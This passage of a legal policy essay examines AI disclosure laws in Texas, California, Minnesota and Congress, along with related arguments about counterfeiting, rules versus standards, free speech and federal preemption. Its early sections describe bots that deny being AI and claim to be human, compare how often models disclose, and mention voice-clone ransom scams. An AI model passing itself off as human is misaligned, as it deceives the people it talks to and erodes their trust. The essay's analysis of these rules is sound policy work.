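People who want to know whether they are talking to an AI often don't ask directly. *RealityTest* showed 784 people a conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31 percent of the responses were direct questions. Another 18 percent were personal questions such as "Are you married?", 11 percent set a task such as a video call, and 3 percent tried to exploit a known weakness of AI systems. The remaining 37 percent contained no explicit test, partly because some people misunderstood the exercise.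 Of the responses that did contain a test, about half were direct questions.

If Sam's 1,000 customers answered as Yan and colleagues' participants did, 160 would be unsure what Sam was. If all 160 tried to find out and 31 percent of them asked directly, Sam would get about 50 questions. A model that disclosed as often as GPT-5.1 would tell 43 of those customers that Sam was an AI, and one like GPT-4o would tell six or seven. More customers than this may ask, since direct questions were most common in service settings. But the roughly 520 customers who took Sam for a person would have no reason to ask.

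Gausen and colleagues concede that people may not think to ask whether they are talking to an AI. Their example is a kidnapping scam in which a criminal clones a relative's voice and demands a ransom. A parent who hears their child crying on the phone won't stop to ask whether the voice is AI-generated. Gausen and colleagues hope that public campaigns will teach people to ask, which might help with customer service but seems unlikely to help much in a panic.

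Asking can also be awkward. People were less likely to ask directly in dating scenarios, probably because a real match might take offence. People with more experience of AI were more likely to ask directly, so a duty to disclose only on request may do the least for people unfamiliar with the technology.

An honest human and a lying bot also give the same answer when asked if they are human. Suppose people question 100 parties, half of which are bots, and every bot that doesn't disclose claims to be human. If the bots disclose 86 percent of the time, 57 parties will say they are human, and 50 of them will be telling the truth. If the bots disclose 13 percent of the time, about 93 will say so, and believing them will be little better than guessing. A law that most companies obey would make "I'm human" more believable, which would help real employees whom customers mistake for bots, but also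 scammers who ignore the law.

For these reasons, a request rule is a weak substitute for a notice but a useful addition to one. The EU guidelines and Washington's law combine the two, and California's failed AB 410 would have required bots to identify themselves without being asked. A notice reaches people who would never ask, while a truthful answer helps those who missed the notice, didn't understand it or, like Wongbandue, still had doubts.

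## Duties that apply to every AI conversation

Texas requires public agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI, even if that is obvious. Legislators in California, Minnesota and Congress have proposed wider duties, but none has become law.

### What an unconditional duty leaves out

An unconditional duty applies regardless of what users believe, who they are or what they ask. The law must still define whose AI the duty covers, and a narrow definition can exempt more conversations than a reasonable-person test would. New York's 2025 law, for example, requires a notice to every user of a companion chatbot but doesn't cover a shop's chatbot.

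The Texas rule comes from the state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas *Business and Commerce Code* now requires a government agency that offers consumers an AI system to tell each of them, before or at the time of the interaction, that they are interacting with an AI. The duty applies "regardless of whether it would be obvious to a reasonable consumer", whereas the law Colorado passed in 2024 exempted obvious cases. The Texas duty doesn't cover private shops, so this law doesn't require a retailer in Houston to give a notice when it runs Sam.

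Health care providers must give the same notice by the date they first provide the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The drafting is awkward because the duty arises whenever a provider uses AI "in relation to" care, but the notice tells patients that they are interacting with an AI. If a radiologist uses AI software to help read a scan, the patient never interacts with it, so the notice would be literally false. A judge would presumably accept a notice that the clinic uses AI.

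The rule is also unclear about which public bodies it covers. The chapter defines "governmental entity" to exclude public universities and hospital districts, but the disclosure section uses the undefined term "governmental agency". A state university with an admissions chatbot could argue either way, though adding the notice would be simpler.

The notice must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, and it can't use a dark pattern (a design that manipulates users). An agency may give the notice through a hyperlink to another web page. A link that reads "You are chatting with an AI" would inform people even if they didn't click it, but almost nobody would learn this from a link that reads "About this service". In that case, the agency would have to argue that the notice was still conspicuous.

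Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, and only after giving the offender 60 days to fix the problem. An agency that ran an unlabelled chatbot for a year could add the notice, document the change, adjust its policies and pay nothing. If it ignored the warning, it would owe $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it couldn't.

### Wider proposals and where they stand

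As first written, California's AB 410 would have required every bot to disclose that it was not human. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then narrowed the duty to bots that a reasonable person "could believe" are human, which would exempt a bot called BootBot and cartoon characters in video games. The bill's author also agreed to exempt bots with some human oversight. The resulting duty was conditional, but its threshold was low and it covered conversations on every subject.

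Even the narrower bill failed, although the Assembly passed it 77 to 2, according to LegiScan, and nobody voted against it in the Senate's committees. Staff of the California Senate Committee on Appropriations warned in *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) that the new civil penalty of $1,000 per violation might bring significant court costs. The committee held the bill in committee eleven days after the hearing for which they wrote that analysis. Cost may have been the reason, but the committee could also have had doubts about the policy.

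Minnesota's bill was closer to an unconditional rule. Under the Minnesota Senate's *S.F. No. 1886* (2026), a business would commit an unfair or deceptive practice by failing to disclose that somebody was conversing with AI, in text or aloud. The bill had no exemption for cases where this was obvious. Even if the business gave notice, it would be liable if it misled a reasonable person into believing they were dealing with a human. That clause could have applied to Sam's photograph even with an AI label beneath it.

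The same bill would have required any business that uses AI to offer people a human to talk to, with no exception for small firms. Read literally, it would have applied even to a bakery that used AI only to forecast demand for bread. Injured people could have claimed up to $1,000 in fixed damages, and the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to $5 million. BillTrack50's *MN SF1886* lists the bill as dead on 18 May 2026.

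The broadest disclosure duty proposed in Congress is in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), a bill mainly about children. A substitute text by Senator Josh Hawley would ban AI companions for minors and require publicly available chatbots to disclose to users of every age, at the start of each conversation, that they are AI and not human. It would also bar chatbots from claiming to be human or answering deceptively when asked. The civil penalty could reach $250,000 per violation.

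The GUARD Act excludes software that gives only limited replies and can't answer outside a narrow purpose. A version of Sam that discusses only boots might therefore not have to give notice, while one that users can get to explain algebra would. Companies lobby over definitions like this. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products.

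The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it yet.

The House of Representatives passed a different measure, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 in June, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). The package drew on the U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE BOTs Act* (2025), which as introduced required disclosure only to minors. Several senators consider the House package too weak, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals. A separate bipartisan bill on chatbot transparency, S. 5117, has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since July,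 according to LegiScan's *US SB5117*.

| Measure | Who would have to disclose | Even if the AI is obvious? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, chapter 552 | Government agencies and health care providers | Yes, expressly | In force |
| California, AB 410 as amended | People who use a bot without human oversight | No | Failed |
| Minnesota, SF 1886 | Businesses | Yes | Failed |
| GUARD Act | Anyone who offers the public a chatbot, with an exception for narrow ones | Yes | Passed a Senate committee |
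| KIDS Act | Chatbot providers, to minors | Apparently yes | Passed the House |

### The argument from counterfeiting

The best-known arguments for a universal duty are older than most of these bills. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, proposed such a duty in *Turing's Red Flag* (2016), two years before Google demonstrated Duplex. The title refers to an 1865 British law that required someone to carry a red flag on foot ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. Walsh would require designers to make autonomous systems hard to mistake for anything else, and would require the systems to identify themselves at the start of an interaction. For example, other drivers may need to treat a self-driving car differently from one driven by a person, and poker players may not want to bet against a machine.

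The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a more alarming case in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay in The Atlantic. Forged banknotes harm people besides the shopkeepers who accept them, because they give everyone a reason to doubt real money. Dennett thought AIs posing as people would similarly weaken trust between humans, on which democracy depends. He wanted to outlaw making counterfeit people or passing them on, with severe penalties.

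Frank Pasquale, a law professor, uses the same metaphor in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020). One of the four laws he proposes is that AI should not counterfeit humanity. His concern is closer to dignity. People owe each other attention and respect that they don't owe to software, and a company that fakes a human voice or face claims that respect under false pretences.

Some of the detection evidence fits Dennett's prediction, since listeners in Müller and Choong's game and clients of the Indian helpline became more suspicious of real people over time. Neither study shows that undisclosed bots caused this distrust, and news stories about AI could have caused it on their own.

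The counterfeiting metaphor doesn't support requiring a notice on every chatbot. Nobody prosecutes the makers of Monopoly money, because nobody could spend it in a shop. Similarly, BootBot's name and face show that it is a robot. The metaphor therefore supports a duty to disclose for any AI that could pass as human, in any setting, which is roughly what AB 410 became after its amendments.

The same argument also supports requiring more than a notice from convincing bots. Duplex eventually announced itself and still said "um", which would satisfy most disclosure laws but probably not Pasquale. Of the three proposals, only Walsh's clearly requires a machine to identify itself even when it is already recognisable as one. Its model is discouraging, because Parliament had abandoned the red flag requirement by the end of the nineteenth century.

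### Why a fixed rule can be cheaper

The practical reason to cover obvious bots is to avoid disputes about which bots are obvious. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist, analysed the choice between two kinds of law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles in advance what is allowed, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a judge to decide afterwards. Rules usually take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to follow and enforce because people have to interpret them case by case. A rule therefore tends to be the better choice when the same situation arises often.

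Suppose 10,000 businesses in a state run chatbots. Under a reasonable-person standard, each pays $500 for advice on whether its bot could mislead anyone, for a total of $5 million. Under a fixed rule, the legislature spends an extra $200,000 studying the matter and each business spends $20 adding a line of text, for a total of $400,000. If only 100 businesses had chatbots, the standard would be cheaper, at $50,000 compared with $202,000 for the rule. These sums are invented, but chatbots are now common enough that the first case is surely the realistic one.

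A duty that applies to every conversation should also make enforcement cheaper. A prosecutor in Minnesota could have shown that the notice was missing with a screenshot of Sam's chat window, while one in Maine may need a survey of 1,000 customers to show that the window misleads people.

The savings are smaller than they look. Careful companies already label every bot to avoid the legal question, so under either law many would pay for the notice but not for legal advice. A fixed duty to disclose also still leaves companies with a standard to interpret if the notice has to be "clear and conspicuous", as it does in Texas. Specifying the notice's words, size and position would make the rule cheaper, but it would then fit phone calls and smart speakers badly.

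### Objections from users, artists and the police

A law that covers every bot requires some notices that tell people what they already know. Each of these seems to do little harm, judging by the redundant AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The larger worry is that people will get used to notices and stop paying attention to them, though there is still little evidence of this. An advantage over a conditional rule is that a missing notice is a better sign that a human is typing, since no bots are exempt.

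**Fiction and games** are a harder case, mostly because of how the rules are drafted. The GUARD Act requires a notice at the start of each conversation. Suppose a game has 40 villagers who talk freely with the player. If each villager counts as a chatbot, the player might have to read 40 notices. The developer could argue that a villager has a narrow purpose, but a language model can easily go off topic. A legislature could solve this by allowing one notice on the title screen.

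A duty to label every bot is harder to reconcile with art that depends on doubt about whether the author is human. Followers of the Twitter account Horse_ebooks enjoyed what they took for the accidental poetry of a spam program, until an artist revealed in 2013 that he had been writing the posts. No bot law would have applied to him, since he was human, but if every real bot had carried a label, the missing label would have revealed that he wasn't one. Works like this are rare, and a legislature might reasonably accept losing them, but it should make that choice knowingly.

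**Anonymous speech** matters to people who use bots to publish what they couldn't safely publish under their own names. Oakland Privacy, a group that opposed AB 410, told the committee that whistleblowers may come to rely on bots. One of its members had built a bot that posted an alert whenever a local government's agenda included surveillance technology. The group wanted the law to keep its 2018 focus on deceptive bots.

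A label that reads "automated account" doesn't reveal who runs the account, so the duty itself leaves the whistleblower anonymous, but enforcing it could expose them. In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo warn that somebody accused of running an undisclosed bot may have to reveal who they are to prove that a human wrote the posts. An official could make the accusation just to identify an anonymous critic. Pasquale's proposals would make this worse, because another of his four laws requires AI to indicate who created, controls and owns it.

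**Undercover police work** needs an exemption like the EU's, and drafters can forget to include one. For example, police might use an AI that poses as a thirteen-year-old to find adults who approach children online. AB 410 defined the "person" who had to disclose a bot to include governments and their agencies, and it had no exception for investigations, so police would have had to tell suspects at the start of the conversation that the child was a bot. The GUARD Act might not cover the decoy, because it applies to those who make a chatbot publicly available to consumers.

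### Messages written partly by a person

Disclosure laws are mostly written for cases where either a human or an AI is speaking, but much ordinary writing now combines the two. An employee may ask an AI for a draft and change two sentences. A customer may write a message in Polish and have software translate it into English. Someone who lost their speech to a stroke may choose a few words and have an AI turn them into a paragraph. A duty that covered all AI-generated text would put a notice on each of these messages, including those the stroke survivor uses in place of speech.

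Counting words doesn't help much. The test in California's 2018 law is whether "all or substantially all" of an account's posts come from something other than a person, which invites arguments about percentages. A customer's machine-translated message is entirely machine-written by that measure, although every thought in it is the customer's.

A better test is whether a person decided to send the particular message and would be accountable for it. AB 410 attempted this with its exemption for human oversight. The committee compared the exemption with an earlier California law on medical messages, which doesn't require an AI disclaimer if a licensed or certified health care provider has read or reviewed the text. A professional is then responsible for the advice the patient receives, even if an AI wrote it.

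Reviewing can become a formality, however. An employee who approves 600 of Sam's replies an hour has six seconds for each, which is too little time to check a refund policy. A legislature could require proper review, as the European Commission does, and insist that the reviewer has the power and time to change the reply. But that would turn a fixed rule that is easy to apply back into a standard that requires judgment in each case.

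### How far the First Amendment allows it

The First Amendment limits laws that make people say things as well as laws that silence them. Courts review most compelled speech strictly, but in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) the US Supreme Court created a more lenient test for laws that require commercial disclosures. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court allowed the state to require lawyers to disclose those costs in such ads. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require the disclosure of factual, uncontroversial information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

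A notice that Sam is an AI should pass that test because it is true and short, concerns the retailer's own service, and corrects an impression the retailer created. The same notice on BootBot is harder to justify, because the state would have to explain what deception it was preventing.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against a California law that required pregnancy centres without a medical licence to say so on their premises and in their advertising. The Court found that California had shown only a hypothetical harm and had imposed too heavy a burden, since a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government notice in as many as 13 languages. A universal AI notice is much less burdensome, but a state would have trouble showing any harm that justified applying it to products such as dishwashers. The ruling gives legislatures good reason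 to collect evidence of people mistaking AI for humans before they act, and to keep the notice to a few words.

The GUARD Act would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to tell users repeatedly that they don't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. For a clinic's symptom checker, that second statement is at least open to dispute. A company could object that Congress was making it say something false about its own product, which *Zauderer* doesn't permit.

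The state may not be able to rely on *Zauderer* when a bot isn't selling anything. A bot's poems or political slogans are much less like the lawyer's advertising in that case, so a court might apply a stricter test. Lamo and Calo don't conclude that every bot law is unconstitutional, but they favour rules aimed at particular harms over a blanket duty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation made a similar argument against AB 410.

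The California committee answered that a language model's output may not be anybody's speech. A bot that picks from prewritten answers conveys its programmer's message, but a language model's developers don't choose its sentences and often can't predict them. The committee relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that constitutional protection might weaken as software acts with less human direction. It also quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein, who thinks a government that restricts the speech of Frankenstein's monster has probably not violated Dr Frankenstein's rights. In May 2025, at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit against the companion chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

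This argument is promising for the state but doesn't cover every case. As the committee conceded, someone who spends days instructing a bot to express their political views can fairly claim that it speaks for them. The notice requirement also compels speech from the company, not just the model, and companies have speech rights. The committee's stronger point is that AB 410 didn't restrict what a bot said as long as it disclosed that it was a bot. The committee also quoted a federal appeals court calling disclosure requirements "routinely upheld".

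The committee saw an important public interest in disclosure wherever a person might reasonably mistake a bot for a human. That argument applies to AB 410 as amended, but not to a duty to label obvious bots. To defend that duty, a state would have to argue that a fixed rule is easier to enforce. Judges may accept this for a badge in a chat window, but ease of enforcement is a weak reason to compel speech outside commerce.

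Texas largely avoids the free speech problem because a state may decide what its own agencies say. Its chapter also cannot be read to impose a requirement that would harm free speech. The Texas rule, the only unconditional one of this kind in force, therefore gives little guidance on whether a state could extend the duty to every shop and website. xAI's suit against Colorado does not settle the question either, because disclosure was a small part of the law it challenged.

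### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress can override state law, and the White House wants it to do so for at least some AI laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

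An order can't repeal a state statute by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, goes further and contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That seems right about presidents but too broad about agencies, which can sometimes override state law when Congress has given them the power. To override state chatbot laws, a federal agency would have to find that power in an existing statute, and the states would almost certainly sue.

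Proposals in Congress differ on how much state law they would override. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft with a three-year override, which Roll Call described as bipartisan in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override applied to state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A law requiring a shop to put a notice on its chatbot would probably have survived, because it regulates how a business uses AI. However, a company could argue that a rule about what a model says when asked whether it is human also regulates development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws.

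By early December, federal proposals had moved somewhat away from overriding state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI, including a revised bill from Trahan, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Among the child-safety bills, the GUARD Act would preserve state laws that protect chatbot users at least as well as it does, and The Record notes that the KIDS Act doesn't block stricter state laws either. If the GUARD Act passed in that form, Sam's retailer would have to meet a national minimum and still check the law in Maine, New Jersey and California.

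Texas has planned for the opposite outcome, in which federal law prohibits states from enforcing AI rules. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) in June 2025, he added a statement, printed with the act, that he would instruct state agencies to protect their federal funding if that happened. The act places a similar limit on Texas cities by overriding any local rule on the use of AI.
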